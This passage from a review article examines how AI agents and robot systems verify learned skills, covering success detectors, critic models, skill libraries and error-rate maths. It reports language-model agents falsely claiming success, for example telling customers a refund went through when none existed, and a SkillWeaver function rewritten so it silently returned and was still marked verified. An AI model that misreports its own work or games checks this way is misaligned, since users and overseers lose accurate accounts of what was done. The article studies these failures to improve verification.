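| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Two of the five differences are too small to mean much. But Guardian's near tie depends on its good results on two sources released by its own developers. On the other eleven, it scored 0.596 and its starting model scored 0.639. The extra training seems to have fitted the specialists to one dataset and made them worse on the rest.

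RoboFAC's published accuracy hides a strong bias toward answering "failure". The reported figure is 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in the test were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. On a balanced sample of the same data, RoboFAC caught all 30 failures but passed only two of the 30 successes. As a gate, it would keep failed skills out of the library but also reject nearly all the successful ones.

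### Leaning towards success

Most of the better detectors seem to make the opposite and more harmful error of passing failed attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning Gemma wrote before its answers and found that it often noted a problem but passed the attempt anyway. After one failed stacking task, its reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly inside the bowl. In a third, two of the three camera views showed grapes still on the table, but Gemma relied on the other view, where they appeared to be in the gripper.

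The paper's summary calls this a systematic bias, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers read a small share of one model's errors without a fixed procedure, and they write that this part of the analysis has no statistical support. One data source consists of 30 scripted kitchen episodes, all failures, so it measures false positives directly. Gemini judged 18 of them successful in the main test and 13 in a rerun, which are high rates, though from a narrow sample.

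If the bias is real, it would lower the share of skills in the library that work. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 might pass 90% of working skills and 36% of failed ones. If a fifth of the candidates worked, 38% of the admitted skills would work, compared with 46% if the detector had the same balanced accuracy but misjudged working and failed skills at equal rates.

Longer reasoning is unlikely to make the judgments more accurate. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, perhaps because it reasoned longer on difficult cases.

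A majority vote among the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. If three detectors with balanced accuracies of 0.77, 0.75 and 0.69 made their mistakes independently, and equally often on successes and failures, a vote would reach about 0.83. Many of the detectors' errors differ, but they share enough errors to cancel most of the benefit of voting, and the vote costs about three times as much to run.

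Cropping the image helped slightly more, raising mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. One copy of Gemini took four frames and the instruction and drew a box around the region that would show whether the robot had succeeded. A second copy then judged the attempt from that region alone. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Balanced accuracy rose 10.7 points on one simulated source and fell 4.5 points on a bin-picking source. On assembly it rose from 0.567 to 0.591.

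### Training a model to give rewards

Some researchers are more hopeful, because policies trained on a model's scores can improve even when the scores are imperfect. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained vision-language models to rate a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Public robot datasets consist largely of successes, so the researchers had to create failures from successful videos by cutting them short or changing the instruction. With a new instruction, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to put it on a shelf. Training the smaller of their two models without these artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

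On the project's own benchmark of 2,831 attempts, RoboReward-8B came first of 22 models, with an average error of 0.67 points, and GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69. The test probably favours both models, because GPT-5 mini planned and checked the altered examples, and the people who verified the final labels could see its reasoning. Average error also gives little weight to near misses. Scoring a 4 as a 5 counts as an error of only one point, but a gate that admits only 5s would wrongly accept that attempt.

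That may help to explain the poor FailBench result, which depends on a yes-or-no verdict. On a sample from RoboReward's own benchmark that excluded near misses, RoboReward-8B and its starting model both scored 0.71. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' simulations, policies learned almost as fast from a model of graded progress as from the true reward, but much more slowly from a model of success or failure. A model can evidently be useful as a reward without being a good judge of whether a robot succeeded.

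*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons to the training. Given two recordings, the model predicts which one better completes the task, so it can learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored. Its training data also include videos played partly in reverse, which imitate a robot undoing its own work. It also estimates progress frame by frame and predicts whether the task is complete. On recordings from three universities that no tested model had been trained on, it ranked failed, partial and successful attempts more accurately than RoboReward.

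Both groups then used the scores to train real robots. The table gives success rates, each measured over 20 trials. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward-8B for the first two tasks, and Liang and colleagues used the smaller RoboReward-4B for the last two.

| Task | Before training | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | RoboReward | Robometer | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 10% | 50% | not tested | 75% |
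| Open a drawer | 10% | 45% | 80% | not tested | 90% |
| Single-stage task | 20% | not tested | 55% | 85% | not tested |
| Two-stage task | 20% | not tested | 20% | 70% | not tested |

Policies trained on these models can clearly improve. The differences between the models are less certain, because 55% and 85% are only 11 and 17 successes in 20 trials.

The errors resemble those in FailBench. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robot work, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed. When prompted, it described the video as showing the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, even though its training included mismatched instructions. These false successes ended episodes early and rewarded the mistake, so the robot learned to repeat it.

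Unlike with the naive classifiers, the policies did not learn to exploit these errors during training, but the tests were undemanding. The runs lasted 6,000 and 10,000 steps, and both groups used an algorithm that steers an already trained policy by choosing its random starting noise, which probably keeps the robot close to movements it already knew. Neither result shows what would happen if a policy had more time or freedom to find the judge's mistakes. Robometer also has no access to contact forces, and Liang and colleagues warn that it may miss force-dependent failures until they become visible. Robometer was not among FailBench's 13 detectors.

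### What robot systems keep on a model's verdict

Several systems already use such verdicts to decide what a robot keeps. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues describe one, SOAR, in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024). The robot practises by itself, a frozen vision-language model picks out the successful recordings, and only those are used for retraining. The policy learns to reach a goal image, and a separate model translates instructions into such images. A recording wrongly judged successful should therefore do limited damage, because it still shows how to reach the state in which it ended.

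Robometer can do a similar job by ranking. Liang and colleagues used it to select the 100 segments most relevant to an instruction from a collection of unlabelled robot recordings. Policies trained on these segments succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the best alternative method's selections. Some of the alternatives also found many relevant segments, but more of their selections showed failed or clumsy attempts.

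*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid et al., 2025) uses a model that predicts how many steps remain until the goal, and counts an attempt as a success once the prediction falls below a threshold. The researchers found this significantly more reliable than training the model to classify success directly. A frozen copy of the model provides both the reward and the signal that ends an episode, so one wrong prediction can corrupt both. Training changes the robot's policy and does not produce a separate skill.

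The success rate of a later policy is the natural way to evaluate systems that keep only the attempts a detector judges successful, but it doesn't measure how many of those attempts actually failed.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a true skill library that requires more than video evidence to admit a skill. A language-model agent writes a robot program, studies why it fails and repairs it. In one case, the robot could not reach a radio because its planned positions were too close to a table, so the agent had it try several angles of approach. The agent proposes the repair as a skill, stored as advice with a code sketch where useful. The skill enters the library only if a fresh agent uses it to reproduce the success on the original task.

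*Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out a gap in this rule, since a repair can be reproducible even though the program it came from rarely completes the task. It keeps the second agent's check and also requires the source program to succeed from at least 8 of 15 starting positions. A separate service counts the successes from the simulator's records, and the agents can read the library but not write to it. A program that works 30% of the time has a 5% chance of reaching 8 out of 15. The protection is somewhat weaker in practice, because the agent revises its program on the same 15 positions and chooses which version to submit.

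With this rule as the only change, final success on 60 simulated tasks rose from 70.1% to 81.3%. Once the library is complete, the system retries tasks that went badly, and the improvement came entirely from these second attempts. First-attempt success was lower under the stricter gate, at 54.0% against 61.3%. Eighteen tasks then recovered to at least 80% on the second attempt, compared with an average of seven under the old rule. This would be expected if the stricter gate produced a better library, but two complete runs under the old rule ended at 63.6% and 76.6%, so luck could account for a good part of the difference.

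## How does a language-model agent check a skill before storing it?

A robot's success detector usually has to work from camera images, but an agent in a game or a web browser can often get the state of its world as text. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent, Voyager, that uses such text in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. Voyager invents its own tasks of this kind, writes a program for each one, and stores the program if a critic accepts the result.

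### How Voyager decides what to store

The agent repeats the following steps:

1. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, proposes a task that suits the agent's possessions and past successes, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. The system retrieves the five most relevant skills from the library, and GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task, which can call them.
3. The function runs in the game. The system collects the messages that the function printed, any error from the interpreter, and the agent's new state.
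4. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, receives the task and the new state. It writes out its reasoning, gives a verdict of true or false and, after a failure, adds advice.
5. If the verdict is false, the messages, errors and advice go back into the prompt for the next version of the function. After four rounds without a pass, the agent moves on and the task joins a list of failures, which the agent can try again later.
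6. If the verdict is true, the system stores the latest version of the function. A smaller model, GPT-3.5, writes a description of the code, which the system uses to find the skill later.

GPT-4 uses the messages and errors to revise its programs. When a message showed that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks, GPT-4 added a step to get them. After an error showed that Minecraft has no acacia axe, it changed the program to make a wooden axe.

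The critic's prompt lists the agent's inventory, equipment, health, hunger and position, the time and type of terrain, the blocks nearby and the contents of any chests. It also includes general advice from GPT-3.5 about how to do the task, but not the messages, the errors or the program itself.

The inventory is an exact environment signal, but the critic still has to interpret it. If the task is to mine three wood logs and the inventory holds two oak logs and two spruce logs, the critic has to count both kinds. If the task is to mine iron ore, it has to accept raw iron, the item that mining the ore yields. A programmer could write a rule for each of these cases, but Voyager generates its tasks as it runs, and Wang and colleagues used a language model to avoid writing a new rule for each one.

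A unit test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the result with an answer fixed in advance. Voyager has no such answers, so its check is not a unit test, although Li's survey lists it as one.

### What the critic can miss

The critic's prompt includes worked examples, and several of them infer an event from the trace it usually leaves. Rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent killed a zombie. A full hunger bar counts as proof that it ate, and nearby farmland and wheat as proof that it planted a seed. The critic receives only the state after the program has run, so it can't tell whether the trace was already there. A program that did nothing could therefore pass, since rotten flesh can also come from fishing, the hunger bar may already have been full, and Minecraft's villages have their own wheat fields.

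The task proposer makes such cases less likely, because it sees the inventory and is instructed to look for new things. Its prompt also rules out tasks that the critic can't confirm from the player's status, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a given shape, along with all building, planting and trading. The critic therefore gets mostly tasks it has enough information to judge, but the library is narrower. When Wang and colleagues wanted Voyager to build a house, a person replaced the critic, because the agent couldn't see what it had built.

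The Voyager paper describes only one misjudgement by the critic, a false rejection in which it failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. The paper calls such failures occasional and gives no rate. The critic ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so a second attempt that ended in a similar state would probably get the same wrong verdict.

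A correct verdict can also let a fragile skill into the library, because it covers only one run from one starting state. The paper prints five skills from Voyager's library, and one of them, for making wooden planks, has a bug. The program looks for a log in the inventory and records its type. If it finds none, it mines one but doesn't update the recorded type, so it tries to craft planks of an undefined type and fails. The agent presumably had a log when the critic passed this skill. Another of the five, for mining deepslate, a type of stone, equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the agent has one. The prompt for writing programs includes a warning against assumptions about the inventory, but the critic couldn't enforce this because its input didn't include the code.

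### What happened without the critic

Wang and colleagues removed parts of Voyager one at a time to see how much each contributed. Without the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item, and the researchers rank it as the most important type of feedback. The full system found 63 kinds of item in 160 rounds of prompting, so a 73% drop would leave about 17.

The result doesn't show how much the critic improves the library, because removing the critic removed its other functions along with the admission gate. The critic also gives advice after a failure and determines when the agent stops revising. Its verdicts supply the lists of completed and failed tasks that the proposer uses to choose the next task.

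The loss of the stopping signal may explain much of the drop. Without a critic, the agent spent four rounds on every task, even easy ones, so it could attempt only 40 tasks if it had the same 160 rounds. Later rounds could also have damaged a program that already worked. Wang and colleagues do not report which programs this version stored, so there is no way to compare what share of the programs in each library worked.

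Another experiment suggests that bad skills were not the main problem. A version of Voyager with no skill library still made iron tools in all three runs, after 29 rounds on average, compared with 21 for the full system. Its progress levelled off only later. If removing every skill slows the agent so little at that stage, a library with some broken skills would probably not reduce its discoveries by 73%, although a library of mostly broken skills could be worse than none.

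Wang and colleagues also compared Voyager with AutoGPT, a popular agent program. Their version of AutoGPT treated a subgoal as complete if the code ran without an error, and Voyager found 3.3 times as many kinds of item. But AutoGPT also lacked a skill library and Voyager's way of choosing tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the weaker check. They also tested Reflexion, in which a language model reflects on its mistakes. It had Voyager's critic but collected only five kinds of item in each run. Its single task was to explore and get as many items as possible, which gives a critic no clear end state to check.

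Tests on new tasks give better, though indirect, evidence that many of the stored skills worked. Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11, averaging 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

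### SkillWeaver: judging the practice run, then running the function

On websites, an agent gets less exact information than in Minecraft, since a page may not show whether an action had the intended effect. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores a website before any user gives it a task. The agent proposes a short, reusable skill, such as identifying a pill from its markings, and practises it by clicking and typing. The system then checks the result in two stages.

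A language model judges whether the practice run succeeded, using the task, a log of the agent's actions and the resulting pages, and a final screenshot. If it judges the run successful, a model turns the log into a Python function that controls the browser. An automatic scan then checks the function for common coding mistakes, and finding any triggers a request for a new version.

The system then runs the function. If the function needs inputs, such as a product name, a language model makes them up. In their overview, Zheng and colleagues also mention feedback from the judge at this stage. But when they describe failures, they write that a function counted as "verified" if it ran without raising an exception (an error that stops the program).

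Neither stage shows that the function does what it is meant to do. The judge assesses the practice run before the function exists, and the later run only checks the function for errors. If the judge wrongly passes a failed practice run, the function may repeat the failure without raising an exception.

Running the code catches some mistakes precisely. One function was supposed to delete old branches (parallel versions of the code) from a software project, which required typing "delete" into a confirmation box. The run stopped with an error because two text boxes on the page matched the function's description of the box. The agent fixed the function by limiting the search to the confirmation window.

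In another case, the agent removed the errors without fixing the problem. A function for changing a product's stock quantity couldn't find the buttons it needed. The model added checks so that, if a button was missing, the function printed a message and returned. The function could then finish without changing anything, and the system marked it as verified. The instructions prohibited catching errors merely to print them, but these checks prevented the errors from arising. Zheng and colleagues recognise that this measure had unintended consequences. The function's description, which a later agent would read when choosing a skill, also reported earlier successes, including supposedly setting a product's quantity to 50.

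Voyager would be even more exposed to this problem if it relied on errors alone, because Wang and colleagues built error handling into the basic game commands to keep programs running. In their paper, one program for mining cobblestone posts a chat message saying that it failed to make a pickaxe, then ends normally. A check for exceptions would pass this program, but Voyager's critic would detect that the inventory had no new cobblestone.

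Some skills are hard to verify without real inputs. SkillWeaver could not verify a skill for adding a collaborator to a project because it had no real email addresses to test it with. It tested a discount skill with a made-up code, "DISCOUNT10", which the shop rejected as invalid. Zheng and colleagues list this skill as correct, and it does enter the code in the right place, but the test couldn't show whether a valid code would lower the price.

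On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on websites modeled on real ones, access to the resulting skill libraries raised the success rate of a GPT-4o-based agent from 22.6% to 29.8%. Zheng and colleagues did not test a version without the checks, so it is unknown how much the checks contributed to this gain.

### Agent Skill Induction: doing the task again with the new skill

A stricter check is to make the agent repeat the task using the skill it has just written. Agent Skill Induction (ASI), a system that learns while it works through users' requests, does this (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025, *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet does every job in the system, including judging.

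Suppose a shop owner wants to know how many reviews contain the word "satisfied". The agent opens the reviews, searches for the word and answers "2". A critic reads the request, the agent's actions, the final page and the answer, and decides whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, the model writes one or more functions that cover parts of the procedure, such as opening the review page and searching the reviews. It also rewrites the original list of actions to call these functions.

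The rewritten list still ends by sending the answer "2", so running all of it would give the right answer even if both functions were broken. ASI therefore deletes every ordinary action after the last call to a new function, runs the rest on the website, and has the agent finish the task from there. If the search function didn't work, the agent wouldn't see the right reviews and would have to find another way to the answer.

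The functions used in this second attempt enter the library if it meets three conditions:

- The critic judges that the attempt completed the task.
- The attempt called at least one new function.
- Every call to a function changed the web page.

The last two conditions don't depend on a model's judgement, but a page can change for an irrelevant reason. SkillWeaver's faulty stock function began by opening the product's page, so it would have met the third condition. ASI would have had to rely on its critic to detect that the quantity hadn't changed.

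ASI runs its critic twice on each task, once before writing the functions and once after running them. The second verdict adds less if the critic repeats its mistakes. Suppose a third of attempts succeed, about the rate for this agent without skills, and the critic is wrong 20% of the time in each direction. Of the attempts that pass one verdict, 67% are real successes. A second verdict with independent errors would raise this to 89%, but if the critic made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 67%. The same model judges the same request from similar actions both times, so its errors are unlikely to be independent.

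Re-running a task that changes a website is a fair test of the new function only if the site starts from its original state. If the first attempt put an item in the shopping cart and nobody removed it, the item would still be there at the end of the second attempt, whether or not the function worked.

### How much ASI's check contributed

ASI solved 40.4% of all WebArena tasks. The same model solved 32.7% with no skills and 36.3% with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), an earlier method that stores skills as text and doesn't check them by running them. Wang and colleagues attribute ASI's advantage mainly to its check. To test this, they compared four setups on the benchmark's 187 shopping-site tasks.

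| Stored skill | Checked by running it | How the agent gets it | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | As notes in its prompt | 61 (32.6%) |
| Program | Yes | As notes in its prompt | 68 (36.4%) |
| Program rewritten as text | Yes | As notes in its prompt | 73 (39.0%) |
| Program | Yes | As an action it can call | 75 (40.1%) |

The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of text, where the skills that had passed the check led by 12 tasks. Even this gap is uncertain, because AWM, which appears to be the same arrangement as the unchecked text, solved 65 of the shopping tasks in the paper's main results. Against that score, the lead is only eight tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

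AWM's and ASI's skills also differed in more than the check. According to Wang and colleagues, AWM's skills often contained redundant steps and details from the original task, and some mixed two procedures, such as searching for a product and adding it to a wish list. Writing a skill as a short program with named inputs could remove many of these faults before any check. To isolate the effect of the check, the researchers would have needed a version of ASI that stored its programs without running them first.

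ASI and AWM learned from similar numbers of attempts that the critic had judged correct, but ASI's programs passed its check in only 15.6% of turns, while AWM added skills in 31.4%. Nobody tested the rejected programs, so it isn't clear how many would have worked.

The extra attempt also takes time, and some settings do not allow it. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) removed only the check from its version of ASI because the study's rules prevented agents from repeating a task. An agent that sends messages or makes purchases for real users would face a similar restriction.

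### What each kind of check can detect

Li's survey covers several other checks, such as scanning the code without running it or asking a panel of models to judge it. Some systems also use unit tests. A critic that writes such tests must specify a starting state, a call to the skill and the expected result. The computer then compares the actual result with the expected one, though the critic still decides what to test. For SkillWeaver's stock function, a test could set the quantity to 50, reload the page and check that the field contains 50.

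The table shows the expected results of applying three kinds of check to the faults described above. These expectations are based on the information available to each check, because none of the three papers measured how often its judge marked a failure as a success.

| Fault | Run the skill and look for errors | Critic reads a record of the run | Critic writes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two text boxes match the description | Finds it and locates the cause | Finds it if the task is visibly unfinished | Finds it |
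| The function can't find a button and returns quietly | Misses it | Finds it if the record includes the old quantity | Finds it if a test reads the quantity back |
| The item was there before the program ran | Misses it | Misses it if the record covers only the final state | Finds it if a test starts without the item |
| The program fails when the agent has no logs | Finds it only if the run starts without logs | Finds it only if the run starts without logs | Finds it if a test starts without logs |
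| The model has misunderstood the task | Misses it | Probably misses it if the critic shares the misunderstanding | Probably misses it for the same reason |

Tests can start from several different states, while the other two checks usually cover only the state the agent was in. One test with an empty inventory would have exposed the bug in Voyager's plank-making skill. A test also gives a definite result that the agent can use to revise the program, and the system can keep the test and rerun it after storing the skill.

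The quality of the tests still depends on the model that writes them. If the model misreads a task that asks for three planks as asking for three logs, it will probably write a program that collects logs and a test that counts them. Tests also need realistic inputs, which SkillWeaver lacked for its collaborator skill. Reading the record of an attempt avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs when the attempt came from a real request, because its inputs are real.

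Running a skill to check it can also have side effects, whether the aim is to find errors or to compare the result with a test. One of SkillWeaver's functions checks out the current shopping cart, and its log records a completed order. This was harmless because the shop was simulated. On live websites, Zheng and colleagues told the agent to avoid actions with side effects, such as creating accounts or contacting other users, so it could not practise or test such skills there.

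## How often do language-model critics pass skills that fail?

*OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a critic passes a skill that fails, which the papers on Voyager, SkillWeaver and ASI do not. In the OpenSkill system, an agent receives only a task description, researches the subject on the web and writes skills as instructions and scripts. A critic then writes tests for the skills without access to the benchmark's own tests. The researchers later compared the critic's verdicts with the results of those hidden tests on 84 tasks.

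### From error rates to library purity

As before, *p* is the share of candidate skills that work, and *t* and *f* are the shares of working and failed skills that the gate admits. The precision formula then gives the library's purity at admission:

purity = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same relation is simpler in odds, the ratio of working skills to failed ones:

odds after the gate = odds before the gate × *t*/*f*

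The critic affects the library's purity, meaning the share of its skills that work, only through the ratio *t*/*f*, where *t* is the rate at which it passes working skills and *f* is the rate at which it passes failed ones. If the two rates are equal, the critic does not improve purity, however many skills it rejects.

Yan and colleagues' results for skills written and tested by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 come to these counts:

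| | Worked on the hidden tests | Failed the hidden tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic passed | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Critic failed | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

The critic passed 33 of the 41 working skills, so *t* is 0.80, and 25 of the 43 failed ones, so *f* is 0.58. The ratio *t*/*f* is only about 1.4. Overall, 49% of the skills worked, compared with 57% of the 58 that the critic passed. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is about 44% to 69%.

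If only a fifth of the candidates worked, the same critic would build a library in which 26% of the skills work. Raising *t* to 1, so that the critic never rejected a working skill, would increase that share only to 30%. Cutting *f* to 0.05 and keeping *t* the same would increase it to 80%.

These figures depend on what counts as working. Yan and colleagues ran each finished skill five times and counted it as working if its reward was above zero. According to their appendix, this required every hidden test to pass in every run. If so, each working skill would have a reward of 1, and the average reward would equal the share of working skills. But the average was 43.6% and the share was 48.8%, so a skill probably counted as working if at least one of its runs passed. Anyone building a library of reliable skills would have to count more of the 58 passes as errors.

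A good outcome also doesn't prove that the skill helped. Without any skill, the same agent had an average reward of 25.5%, so it would probably have completed some of the 41 tasks even with a useless skill.

### What the tests missed

The critic in OpenSkill writes a script of exact checks, some based on facts from the web, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset. A skill passes only if its output satisfies every check. Yan and colleagues sorted the 25 false passes by how much of the hidden test suite the skill satisfied:

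- Twelve were near misses, which passed 81% of the hidden tests on average and failed on a few edge cases.
- Eleven were partly correct, with an average of 52%. A typical output was a well-formed data file containing wrong numbers.
- Two were completely wrong. One involved searching for similar chemicals and the other translating code, and in both cases the critic lacked the knowledge to write a meaningful test.

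Counting the near misses as working skills would raise the share of passed skills that work from 57% to 78%. That might be reasonable for a skill that drafts a report for a person to correct, but not for a calculation that other programs rely on.

Five of the eight false rejections happened because the tests failed to run properly, mostly on unusual tasks such as repairing a build system. In the other three, the skill passed at least 89% of the critic's tests but failed one or two that were too strict.

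Yan and colleagues also measured how many of the hidden tests' purposes the critic's tests covered. For 15 tasks with 135 hidden tests, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that at least one of the critic's tests addressed the purpose of 120 hidden tests (88.9%). Precision could still be as low as 57% because a test can address the right purpose but use the wrong expected value. A test that accepts any positive total might also count as covering a hidden test that checks the total to two decimal places.

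Even perfect tests for 88.9% of the purposes could leave gaps in most tasks, because the sample averaged nine hidden tests per task and a skill has to pass all of them. If the gaps fell at random, only about 35% of tasks (0.889⁹) would have every purpose covered. The gaps probably cluster, which would make the true share higher. Writing more tests doesn't solve this, since the critic already wrote a median of 3.4 times as many as the benchmark has, and the extra ones mostly checked formats, data types and limits.

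The paper's evidence doesn't support its conclusion that the tests follow the true outcomes "closely enough to gate skill generation on their own". The association between verdicts and outcomes is statistically significant (*p* = 0.035), but that only shows the critic is better than chance. Used as a gate, the critic would have raised purity by eight points but discarded a fifth of the working skills.

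OpenSkill deploys the latest version of a skill after at most a few rounds of revision, even if the tests still fail. Because the tests don't act as a gate, its good final scores are little evidence about gating. The results do suggest that the tests are useful as feedback. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, adding the tests to a version without web research raised the score from 74.5% to 80.8%.

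The critic may also have benefited slightly from the hidden tests. According to the paper's audit, skill creation never runs these tests, but one pass-or-fail bit from them is used when the critic is asked to write deeper tests. A critic without that bit might do worse.

In reSolve, a newer system described in *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026), a critic again writes checks without seeing the hidden tests, but these checks only rank candidates and guide repairs. A hidden grader determines whether the result is correct. Acceptance therefore doesn't depend on the critic's precision, but the system needs a grader, which an agent inventing its own tasks won't have.

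### When the agent reports its own success

Many critics read the agent's account of its work as well as the result, so it matters how often that account is false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied this in 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a customer service simulation. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases such as an agent telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

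The database showed that 1,730 of the runs had failed. Advani sorted them by searching the agent's last message in each for phrases in which it claimed completion or admitted failure. The agent claimed success in 36% of the failures and admitted failure or handed the customer to a person in 44%. The rest were ambiguous. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

The share of failures presented as successes was between 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The two Claude models ranged from 30% to 35%. Qwen's written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

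A gate that accepted every success the agent reported would have *f* equal to this share. If the agent always reported its real successes, then at the overall rate of 36%, about 93% of the success reports in this collection would be true, because 82% of the runs succeeded. If only a fifth of the attempts succeeded, 41% of the reports would be true overall, 66% for the best model and 24% for the worst.

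False success accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system, for example on their own phone. Agents plausibly make fewer false claims when someone else can check them, but Advani presents this as an observation, not a causal finding. Telecom was the only such domain, it had only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways.

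Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where coding agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the study didn't need to interpret their language. The agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. This figure comes from two agent designs and four older models, including GPT-4o. It leaves out 1,042 runs from these designs that stopped without any record. If all of those runs failed, the agents would have falsely reported success in about 49% of all failures.

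### Can a critic detect the false claims?

Advani used five language models, with five different prompts, to judge whether the agent had completed the task in a sample of the tau2-bench runs. The measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a critic rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed, scored 0.64. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

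The critics seem to have relied on confident language. Three of them rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the runs ended with a claim of success rather than an admission of failure.

The best critic reached only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is much weaker evidence because the test compared false successes with admitted failures, and neither group had completed its task. A perfect critic asked about completion would answer "no" to both and score 0.5. Scores well below 0.5 are more informative. Sonnet scored between 0.27 and 0.37, so it tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures.

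Simple text classifiers, which count words and word pairs and learn from labelled runs which ones indicate a false success, did better. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, where they used only the sequence of commands. If a person could review a tenth of the tau2-bench runs, they would see 72% of the false successes if the classifier chose the runs, compared with 13% if the best critic did. But a classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, reached only about 0.69. An agent that keeps inventing new kinds of task would therefore need labelled examples first, as would a robot with a classifier for each task.

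### Critics of web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 critics on 1,302 web-agent runs that experts had labelled as successes or failures. The runs came from four models and five benchmarks, including WebArena, which was also used to evaluate SkillWeaver and ASI. No critic's precision exceeded 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. The most precise critic, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the successes.

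We can calculate *f* for WebArena from the published rates. The GPT-4o critic passed 106 of 119 successful runs and 45 of 191 failed ones, so *t* was 0.89 and *f* was 0.24. It did much better than OpenSkill's critic, though the tasks and the definition of success were different. If 20% of the attempts had succeeded instead of 38%, with the same *t* and *f*, the critic's precision would have dropped from 70% to 49%.

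Some of the mistakes followed the pattern that Advani describes. One agent was supposed to open the item in the second row and second column but opened the second item in the first row. It described this as the right item in its notes, and the critic agreed. In another case, the user asked the agent to buy cereal. The agent only put the box in the shopping cart, but the critic wrote that the agent had bought it.

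Hand-written rules made fewer false passes, with a precision of 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it. Rules that read the state of an application can be much more accurate. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such rules matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks. A language-model critic matched them on 95, and it often had to infer the result from the small part of a terminal window that was visible.

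One successor, *AJ-Bench* (2026), tests critics that can use tools to inspect the environment. Another, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), describes a critic called the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence what counts as success. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots and gives them priority over the agent's claims. It separately checks for unwanted side effects, such as an extra item in the cart.

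Rosset and colleagues compared it with two earlier critics, WebJudge and the critic from WebVoyager, a web-agent project unrelated to the Minecraft agent. The table shows results on 106 runs that outside annotators labelled. The last column applies the purity formula, assuming a fifth of the candidates work.

| Critic | Model | *t* | *f* | Purity if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.60 | 27% |
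| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 42% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.88 | 0.40 | 35% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 41% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 68% |

With a newer model, the older critics passed fewer failures but also rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier had the lowest *f* by a wide margin with the same model, which suggests that a critic's accuracy depends on how it gathers evidence as well as on the model's ability. It still rejected 31% of the successes, but that is often a good tradeoff for a skill library because the agent can try again.

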